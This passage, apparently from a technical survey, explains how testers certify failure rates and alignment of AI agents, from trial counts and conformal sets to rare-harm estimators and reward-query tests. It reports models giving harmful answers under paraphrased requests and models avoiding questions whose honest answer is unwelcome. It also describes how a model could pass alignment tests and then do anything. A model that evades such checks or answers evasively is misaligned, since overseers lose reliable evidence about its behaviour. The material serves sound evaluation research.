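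Allowing a test to stop at any time can require more trials. The score reaches 20 after 73 trials without a failure, 113 with one failure or 153 with two, while a tester who fixes the number of trials in advance needs 59, 93 or 124. In simulations in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, tests that allowed stopping at any time detected a real effect in 17% to 21% of cases at a sample size where a planned test detected it in 52%. But early stopping can save trials when the answer is clear. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robot policies that needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same reliability.

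### Trials that resemble each other

Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always have the same outcome. For estimating an average, m such runs are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a number called the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 runs are worth 9.9, and no number of runs is worth more than 1/ρ = 10.

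In practice, the correlations between runs on the same question are large. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents the same questions up to 64 times. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require several steps and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the agent has to combine information from several documents. At the FRAMES correlations, 64 runs on each of the 50 questions used, or 3,200 runs in total, are only as informative as 70 to 99 independent runs.

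Adding tasks is therefore better than adding repetitions. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between questions contribute five times as much variance as differences between runs. With a budget of 400 runs, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Repeating the scoring helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

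Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure rule or the Clopper–Pearson formula, because it describes the variance of an average, not the probability of a clean record. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of runs, ρ is 0.5, and failure rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary. A tester runs six tasks ten times each. If the 60 runs were independent, the agent would get a clean record 4.6% of the time. Under this model it gets one 41% of the time, while the effective sample size of 10.9 would suggest 57%. To keep the chance of a clean record below 5%, the tester needs 21 tasks with ten runs each, 210 runs in all, or 59 tasks with one run each.

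Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

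Conformal calibration has the system return a set of answers large enough that it usually contains a good one, rather than limiting how often the system errs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies this method to AI systems that outsiders can only query.

The tester asks the system each of, say, 99 questions ten times, ranks the different answers to each question by frequency, and records the rank of the first acceptable one. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 ranks. If the next question comes from the same source, its rank is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the others, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The system answers the new question ten times and returns its most frequent answers, up to the threshold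 rank. If the threshold exceeds the number of different answers, the system flags the set to warn that an acceptable answer may be missing. With at least 90% probability, the set either contains an acceptable answer or, if none came up in the ten attempts, carries the flag.

This guarantee holds for any system, even one that is always wrong, so it does not certify good behaviour. Mouzouni tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The guarantee held for 98.0% of questions, but only 83.8% of the sets contained the right answer, and the flag appeared on 89% of them. An agent that has to act on one answer gains little from such a set.

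The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. Under Mouzouni's bound, 500 calibration questions ensure a miss rate of at most 15.5% with probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05). The guarantee does not apply to any individual question, and it no longer holds if the developer updates the system or the new questions come from a different source. Strict targets again require many labelled questions, with at least 999 needed for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

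Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", an estimate of how often the system's most frequent answer is acceptable. It is 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics. Such an estimate is too high in 40% to 47% of cases, so Mouzouni again uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for a limit with δ = 0.05. This bound is 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower than the estimate.

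## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, more than most testers can run. Several methods are meant to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand runs. They use information that a pass or fail result leaves out, mainly the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). But most of them rely on an assumption that the tester cannot check with so little testing.

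Users send a language model different requests, and the model can answer the same request differently each time. Testing one response per request mostly misses the second kind of variation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

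### Extrapolating from near-failures

A request that has never caused a failure may still have come close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the request's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure p for every request in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
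3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n requests.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000, even though the test would probably have shown no failures.

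The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail is straight on this scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 requests. These forecasts, made from 1,000 test requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

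Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled at least 100 responses per request, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The result is an estimate with no δ, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the estimate: the tail must stay straight up to deployment scale, and the test set must include the kinds of request that score highest in deployment. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If scores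 on common prompts tell us little about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can work.

Forecasts can also be inaccurate for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that any user prompt marked as toxic would get a response beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

One paper proposes training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model guards a password, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that crosses a grid with rare traps. But the training changes the agent, so earlier test results no longer apply. The paper also warns that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

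### Making failures common, then reweighting them

Importance sampling produces actual failures instead of extrapolating from near ones. The tester runs an altered version of the agent that fails more often, and corrects for the alteration by giving each failing run the weight

P(run under the original agent) / P(run under the altered agent).

Successful runs count as zero, and the average over all runs is the estimated failure rate.

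Suppose the refund agent from earlier accepts a forged receipt in 1 run in 10,000. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million ordinary runs. The tester instead builds a version that accepts forged receipts in half of its runs, and weights each failure by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the higher rate. In 100 runs of this version, about 50 fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, also with a standard error of 10%.

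Suppose the original agent also pays a claim twice in 9 of every 10,000 runs, which raises its true failure rate to 0.001. The gullible version does this in only 1 run in 100,000. In 999 out of 1,000 batches of 100 runs, no double payment appears, and the tester again reports 0.0001 with a standard error of 10%, which is a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining batch, one double payment appears with a weight of 0.0009/0.00001 = 90, and the estimate jumps to about 0.9. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all batches equals the true rate, but the estimate from each batch is badly wrong. With 3,000 ordinary runs, the tester would have had a 93% chance of seeing a double payment.

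An unbiased estimate does guarantee a lower limit on the failure rate. Because the estimate is never negative and its average is the true failure rate, it reaches 20 times that rate at most 5% of the time, as with the score in the sequential test. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit that is wrong at most 5% of the time. A certificate needs an upper limit, and no similar rule gives one.

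### How well the estimators work

Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and called it low probability estimation. Given a model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. They wanted such estimates partly because a change in the inputs, such as an attack, can make rare failures common.

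The experiments tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a particular token the top choice of a small model with one, two or four layers. The true rates lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Measuring them took 4.3 billion samples per input distribution, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, with inputs altered to favour the target token, was the most accurate. However, it has to find inputs that trigger the failure, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero. It could therefore miss the failure in a model that misbehaves only after a long secret phrase.

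Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need a failing input. One version splits the model's final internal activation on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into up to 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method also beat direct sampling, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

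The best estimator depends on how much an underestimate matters. Wu and Hilton measured error as r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, but an estimate of zero scores infinity. They avoided infinite scores with a correction that requires knowing the true rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces their measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse underestimates are.

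The same paper also introduces an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million becomes six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, this estimator beat activation extrapolation on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. That is useful to a cautious tester, but it doesn't provide an upper limit on the failure rate.

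Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models. They made a model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled from this version and reweighted the harmful answers. The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near 10⁻⁴. The comparison is weak at such low rates, though, because the 10,000 direct reference samples contain only about one failure.

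Each estimate also covers only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests 25 times without trying to attack the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

Both kinds of error in the refund example occur with real models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a model fine-tuned to write secure code, and made its failures common by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning. In one task, none of the failing programs found by direct sampling appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 1/77 of the true rate, and even the top of its 95% interval was 2% of the true rate. In another task,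 also with no overlap, the estimate was 11 times too high.

The paper's own method, ALE, measures the failure rate at one strength of alteration and uses the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how fast the rate changes at that strength. It then extrapolates back to the unaltered model, again assuming a straight line, this time between the logarithm of the failure rate and the strength of the alteration. With 1,024 labelled runs per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. In one case the estimate was about eight times too low.

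*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't alter the model. The method pauses a set of unfinished responses at intervals, copies those in rare but promising groups and drops some of the others. Weights correct for the copying, so the estimate is unbiased. For a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in a small story-writing model, the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Even so, with 14,336 samples the standard deviation of the estimate was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the rate.

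The advantage of this method is that its samples stay useful if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, reused samples from two methods that favour failures gave failure rates about 60% too low. Estimates from the best versions of their own method were off by 1% to 2%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers more sampling and error-analysis tools for the same problem.

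Almost all of this evidence concerns single responses. For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying the weights of the responses. This multiplication could become a problem for agents that take many steps. If the weight of each step lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the weight of a 50-step run can range from 1/70,000 to 70,000, so a few runs may dominate the estimate.

### Bounds without sampling error

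A language model's possible responses to one request form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful paths would give the exact probability of harm, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the parts of the tree of possible responses that look most likely to lead to harm, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful paths it finds. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search. The method assumes that a classifier can recognise harm and that a harmful response remains harmful whatever follows.

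The search showed that a small Llama model, when asked for the ingredients of an explosive, gives a forbidden answer with a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. It generated 1,000 tokens, and each experiment, covering several settings, took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. The same number of tokens is enough for only 11 to 95 ordinary responses, so the Clopper–Pearson upper limits on the failure probability were between 4% and 28% across the first two experiments. The new method does not lower these limits, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

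In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of harm. Their program always expands the most probable unfinished response. If harmless responses account for 93% of the probability, harmful ones for 2% and unexplored ones for 5%, the probability of harm lies between 2% and 7%. These limits hold with certainty for the given model, request and classifier, so they need no δ. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of expansion reaches the same level of detail with fewer runs of the model.

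The test covered five open models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The program ran a model up to 2,500 times per prompt, which took about two minutes, and responses were limited to 32 tokens. A prompt counted as safe if harmless responses made up at least 90% of the probability. By this lenient standard, Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 of the toxicity prompts, risky on 54 and undecided on 104. On average, 22% of the probability was still unresolved. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million would require showing that harmless responses make up at least 99.9999% of the probability, and the computation needed grows with the length of the response.

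Extending the guarantee beyond a single prompt reintroduces δ. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial prompts and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number certified as risky. On the privacy task, this showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for each model. For models that reason before answering, they sampled the reasoning and bounded only the final answer, so the test could still miss rare harmful reasoning.

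### What takes the place of trials

The methods differ in what they ask the tester to accept in place of more trials:

| Method | Trials and computation | Assumption in place of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trials | 3 million for a rate of one in a million | None beyond independent trials from the right pool | Upper limit with a δ |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast 10,000 to 90,000 | Straight tail and representative requests | Estimate |
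| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 500 responses per request for rates near 10⁻⁴ | The altered model produces every important kind of failure | Estimate |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | 1,024 labelled runs per batch, plus unlabelled runs | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Estimate |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | 14,336 responses for a rate near 10⁻⁵ | None for unbiasedness, but a single estimate varies widely | Estimate |
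| Search for harm (Nazeri and colleagues) | 1,000 tokens per setting | The classifier is right, and harm is permanent | Certain lower limit |
| Two-sided search (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Up to 2,500 model runs per prompt | The classifier is right, and responses are short | Certain upper and lower limits |

All the methods except direct trials normally need access to token probabilities or internal activations, which developers have but outside testers often lack.

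The methods that need fewer trials can still be used to reject bad agents early. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and importance sampling gives an estimate of 1 in 100. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower limit of 1 in 2,000, which is above the target. The tester can reject the agent with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, and keep the 30,000 direct trials for an agent that might pass.

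## Testing values and requirements

A failure count includes only the kinds of failure that someone has defined. For example, a company may train its refund agent to reject forged receipts without teaching it anything about other kinds of fraud. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua check for this by testing an agent on requirements it has never encountered, which takes many trials but no assumptions about the agent's goals. Brown and colleagues instead test the agent's reward function. A few questions can be enough for this, provided that the agent acts on a reward function.

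### Requirements the agent has not met

Suppose the company has written 200 requirements and trained its agent to meet them. It wants to know how well the agent meets the requirements in T, the much larger collection those 200 came from. The tester therefore draws new requirements from T, then draws example situations for each one. Either step can produce an unrepresentative sample by chance and mislead the tester.

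Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by the square of the agent's excess loss. If the pass mark is 0.1 and the average loss is 0.5, the score is 0.4² = 0.16. A requirement that the agent meets scores 0. The misalignment gap is

G = (average score over T) − (average score over the training requirements).

A large positive gap means that the agent does much worse in general than it did in training. A small gap is not enough to certify the agent, because one that misses every pass mark by 0.4 scores 0.16 on both training and new requirements and has a gap of zero. The tester also needs a low score on the training requirements, and can measure it with fresh examples of those requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that brings this score to zero under strong assumptions. But they leave open how many training requirements an agent needs before it will also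 meet new ones, so the tester still has to measure the gap.

### What it costs to measure the gap

The simple method estimates the two averages separately and subtracts one from the other. To get within ε of the true gap with error probability δ, it needs

N = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples for each,

and the same number of draws from the training requirements. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples in total.

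N comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each average may be off by ε/2. In the proof, half of that allowance covers random variation in which requirements are drawn, and the other half covers a bias that more requirements cannot remove. Suppose an agent fails exactly half the time on a requirement with a pass mark of 0.5, so that its true score is 0. In ten examples, the tester will sometimes see six or seven failures and record an excess. Samples with only three or four failures don't offset this, because the score can't go below zero. The average recorded score is therefore 1/(8k), or 0.0125 for ten examples. In general the bias is at most 1/(4k), so k has to grow as 1/ε. Since the number of requirements grows as 1/ε², the total number of examples grows as 1/ε³.

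A multilevel estimator reduces this to 1/ε². It scores most requirements on one or two examples each and corrects the bias using a few requirements tested on many examples. To calculate a correction, the tester splits a requirement's examples into two halves and subtracts the halves' average score from the score of the full set. If the halves have average losses of 0.6 and 0.4 and the pass mark is 0.5, they score 0.01 and 0, or 0.005 on average. The full set scores 0, so the correction is −0.005. Corrections based on many examples vary little, so the tester needs to calculate them for only a few requirements.

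The saving appears only at extreme precision. With the constants in the proofs and δ = 0.05, the two methods need:

| Precision ε | Simple: fresh requirements | Simple: examples | Multilevel: fresh requirements | Multilevel: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,506 | 70,120 | 1.0 million | 4.0 million |
| 0.01 | 351,000 | 70 million | 105 million | 442 million |
| 0.001 | 35 million | 70 billion | 10 billion | 46 billion |

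Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples and the number of fresh requirements must both grow at least as fast as 1/ε². The bound on requirements holds even if the tester is told the exact score of each one, because the tester may still have to distinguish a collection in which the agent misses half the requirements from one in which it misses slightly more. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, however, the proof gives minimums of only 157 requirements and 40 examples, so the theory gives the right rate of growth but little information about the actual minimum.

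Squaring also makes ε = 0.1 a much weaker standard than it sounds. An agent that meets every training requirement and misses every new one by 0.3 has a gap of 0.09, so a tester with precision 0.1 could not tell it from an agent that meets every requirement.

### A cheaper test of new requirements

For most certificates the tester only needs evidence that the agent rarely misses a new requirement by much, not the size of the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a test for this that resembles the clean record. Let ε be the share of requirements that the agent may miss by more than a margin γ. The tester draws 2·ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, runs ln 2/(2γ²) examples of each, and accepts the agent only if its average loss on every requirement is within the pass mark. With ε = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the test takes 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 trials.

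With 35 examples, the tester detects a miss of more than 0.1 at least half the time. If the agent misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1, each requirement drawn has at least a 5% chance of revealing this, so the agent passes all 60 draws less than 5% of the time.

The test can often reject good agents. Suppose each requirement allows a 20% failure rate and an agent fails 10% of the time. The agent has a 98% chance of passing any one requirement, but only a 30% chance of passing all 60. With 100 examples per requirement, it would pass all 60 about 95% of the time, but the test would take 6,000 trials.

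### Who draws the requirements

All these guarantees are relative to T, and nobody has a complete list of what people want from which to draw a random sample. A company can hold back some of its own 200 requirements and test on those, but the result then applies only to the kind of requirements its own staff would write.

A team of people can write sixty new requirements, but probably not thousands. An AI system could propose them instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that if the developer fixes this generator in advance and gives it fresh randomness, it defines a population from which requirements can be drawn independently. A generator that adapts to the agent's failures may find more revealing requirements, but the theorems no longer apply because they assume independent draws from one fixed distribution.

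A fixed generator can still leave things out. Suppose it never produces requirements for 20% of what people care about, by weight, and covers the rest in the right proportions. An agent that passes the test above may miss 10% of the generator's requirements. If it also misses everything the generator left out, it misses 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28% of the intended requirements. Testing on ten times as many generated requirements would lower the 10% to 1%, but the agent could still miss almost 21% of the intended ones. To reduce the 20%, the company needs people who would write different requirements, such as customers, fraud investigators or regulators.

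### Turning values into inequalities

Brown and colleagues avoid sampling by assuming more about the agent. They call an agent rational if it always picks an action with the highest expected discounted reward under its own reward function. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, so the agent's weights w′ determine how it behaves everywhere, and the tester only has to check the weights.

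Let a be one of the best actions in state s by the human's standard, and b an action that is not. Φ(s, a) is the list of expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes action a and then follows the human's best policy. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational agent is exactly aligned if

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such s, a and b. Many of these inequalities follow from others, and the tester can drop them.

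The server from earlier needs only one. Suppose updates annoy its users, so the owner's reward is 1 for each working day minus 0.1 for each update, and γ is 0.9. Updating today and every day after yields 9.17 discounted working days and 9.17 updates. Waiting today and updating from tomorrow yields 8.84 working days and 7.84 updates. If the agent's weights are w₁ for a working day and w₂ for an update, the inequality is

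0.33·w₁ + 1.33·w₂ > 0.

An agent that dislikes updates therefore passes if its weight on a working day is more than about four times as large as its weight against an update. For example, an agent with weights (10, −1) passes and one with weights (2, −1) fails. An agent with no preferences also fails, because 0 is not greater than 0.

### What the tester can ask

The number of questions depends on what the agent can answer. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.

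| Type of query | Queries needed | For the server |
|---|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| The reward in a chosen situation | At most k | 2 |
| The value of a state or action | At most k(d + 1) | 6 |
| Which of two runs the agent prefers | Grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy | 2 |
| Which action the agent takes | No finite number gives certainty | None |

For the server, the tester could ask whether the agent prefers a working day to a day of downtime, and whether it prefers six working days with five updates to five working days with no updates (ignoring discounting). An agent that answers yes to both must satisfy the inequality. But an agent that would give up at most 0.22 of a working day to avoid an update also satisfies it and would answer no to the second question, so a short test of this kind can fail aligned agents.

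Action queries can't give certainty because the agent may choose at random. An agent that flips a coin each day to decide whether to update will update ten days in a row about once in 1,000 tries. A tester who can accept some δ can treat these queries as ordinary trials and use the earlier counts for a clean record.

Brown and colleagues also found a test that covers every environment with the same states and the same human reward, even if the actions and their effects differ. The test puts rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In every other state, the agent can either stay or gamble between the best and worst states. For example, suppose the human values a state at 0.5, with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.475 in one test environment and 0.525 in the other. The agent should stay in the first and gamble in the second.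 If it does, its value for the state is within 0.025 of the human's, which is close enough for ε-value alignment if the same holds in every state.

This counts as two queries, but each answer is a complete policy with a choice for every state. The proof also has a gap, because it divides by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Such an agent can give all the right answers, since every choice is equally good to it, and then do anything.

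### How the tests performed

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without entering the water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than through water. In random grids of various sizes, testing the reward weights or preferences identified every misaligned agent. Tests based on actions, including one that queried only the states behind the essential inequalities, failed to identify some.

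Brown and colleagues then tried simulated driving, where the tester no longer knows the human's reward function and has to infer it from the human's preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used only six questions. However, the researchers decided which agents were aligned by checking whether they agreed with the human on a longer list of questions. In a pilot that used the researchers' own preferences instead of simulated ones, accuracy was at most 72% on a set of agents chosen so that roughly half were aligned. They judged those agents by looking at one drive each, a procedure they call unjustified.

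The "agents" in these driving tests were reward functions whose answers followed from their weights. The results therefore show that the questions can separate good weights from bad ones, but they don't show that a real agent has such weights.

### Whether real agents are rational enough

Some evidence suggests that language models have something like a reward function. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking for each model and topic, fitted to some of the choices, predicted 94% of the rest. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

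Models do worse on a harder test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, rewrote 100 statements in seven strengths, each more desirable than the last, and had models compare them with 30 other statements. A model that values a statement should never choose it less often as the statement gets stronger. This held in 59.5% of cases on average, and in 80.1% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The criterion is strict, since one small dip across the seven strengths counts as a violation. But the models could usually recognise the stronger version, picking it 97% of the time in a direct comparison. Reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but the largest size was less consistent than the middle one. That fits poorly with the trend Wang and colleagues found, although the two studies measure different things. Even a clear upward trend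 would not be enough for a proof that requires every choice to fit one reward function.

Asking an agent for its reward weights is the least demanding query, but it looks the least reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models diagnose patients or defer the decision, and inferred from their choices how much weight each model gave to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The inferred weights matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the weights that the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. When the prompt included the probability of illness, the inferred weights matched 85% to 100% of the decisions, so models can be close to rational in a narrow setting. But the inferred weights changed with the prompt, and an agent whose weights depend on the wording of a question doesn't have the fixed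 reward function that the theorem requires.

The preferences a model shows in its choices may also not affect how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if they wrote the best essay, abstract, incident report or translation, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons against work done for one it ranked low, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have tried harder, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The experiment makes a preference questionnaire weak evidence about other behaviour, though it does not show that the models would choose the worse outcome if given control over it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found only a weak match between reported values and choices in realistic scenarios, in people as well as in models. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) points out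 that an agent's values can differ from those of the language model inside it, so the tester should at least question the complete agent.

The assumption of known features is just as demanding. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives features from a written description of a task and sets their weights by asking people about trade-offs. This helps specify what the human wants, but the agent may care about something else. Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which a test whose only features are accuracy and speed would miss.

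*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) takes the features from a language model's own representation of text. It infers a distribution over reward weights from pairs of responses, because many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. The distribution narrows as data accumulate, so the auditor can use its width to measure how much ambiguity is left. But it can narrow around the wrong answer if the true reward is not a weighted sum of those features.

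Human answers can also make the test unreliable. People often value a situation for what it leads to, as when a company likes fast refunds only because they keep customers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing such means with ends can produce a learned reward whose best policy is severely misaligned. A verification test built from answers that confuse the two would pass agents that make the same mistake.

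A tester can check the assumption of rationality by inferring the agent's weights, predicting its choices in new situations and counting the wrong predictions. But the tester must then bound a failure rate again. Showing that the agent departs from its inferred reward in at most 1 of 1,000 choices takes 2,995 correct predictions in a row at δ = 0.05, far more than the handful of questions that are supposed to be enough for a rational agent.

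## Building a policy with a guarantee from a world model

A designer who writes an agent's decision rule doesn't have to infer the agent's values afterwards. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a world model and people's reports of their utilities to construct a probably approximately aligned (PAA) policy, whose expected welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The construction needs an extremely accurate world model and, according to their proof, more computation than any computer could perform.

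### A tree of simulated futures

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to plan with a simulator when the world has too many states to list. For each decision, their planner simulates every action several times from the current state, does the same from each resulting state, and continues to a fixed depth. It then works backwards through this tree to estimate how good each action is in the current state.

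Kearns and colleagues assume that the simulator is accurate and that the rewards are known. Berdoz and Wattenhofer replace the simulator with an imperfect world model and the rewards with people's ratings. Their planner has four settings:

- K is the number of simulated next states used to estimate an action's immediate reward.
- C is the number of simulated next states from which the planner looks further ahead.
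- H is the planning depth, the number of steps the planner looks ahead.
- n is the number of randomly chosen people who rate the simulated states.

The estimated reward r̂(s, a) of action a in state s is the average welfare of the n people over the K simulated next states. The value estimates follow from a recursion that starts with Q̂⁰ = 0:

Q̂ʰ(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ · (average of V̂ʰ⁻¹ over C simulated next states)

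V̂ʰ(s) = the largest Q̂ʰ(s, a) over all actions a.

The agent takes the action with the highest Q̂ᴴ, and builds a new tree for its next decision.

Suppose the server from earlier is working today, and K = C = 3, H = 2 and γ = 0.9. In three simulated updates the server keeps working, so r̂ is 1. In three simulated waits it goes down once, so r̂ is 0.67. The planner then simulates each action three more times to look further ahead, and happens to get the same results. Suppose also that V̂¹ is 1 for a working server and 0 for one that is down. Then updating scores 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and waiting scores 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1.27, so the agent updates the server.

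The size of the tree depends on the number of actions and the settings, but not on the number of states in the world. Kearns and colleagues explain that a small sample can represent the possible next states very poorly and still give a good estimate of their average value, which is all the recursion needs. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy computable if the amount of computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of states, though that amount can still be impractically large.

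### What the theorem requires

Let ΔU be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility, and let d be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-state probabilities and the model's, over all states and actions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's Theorem 2 guarantees that a computable PAA policy exists if

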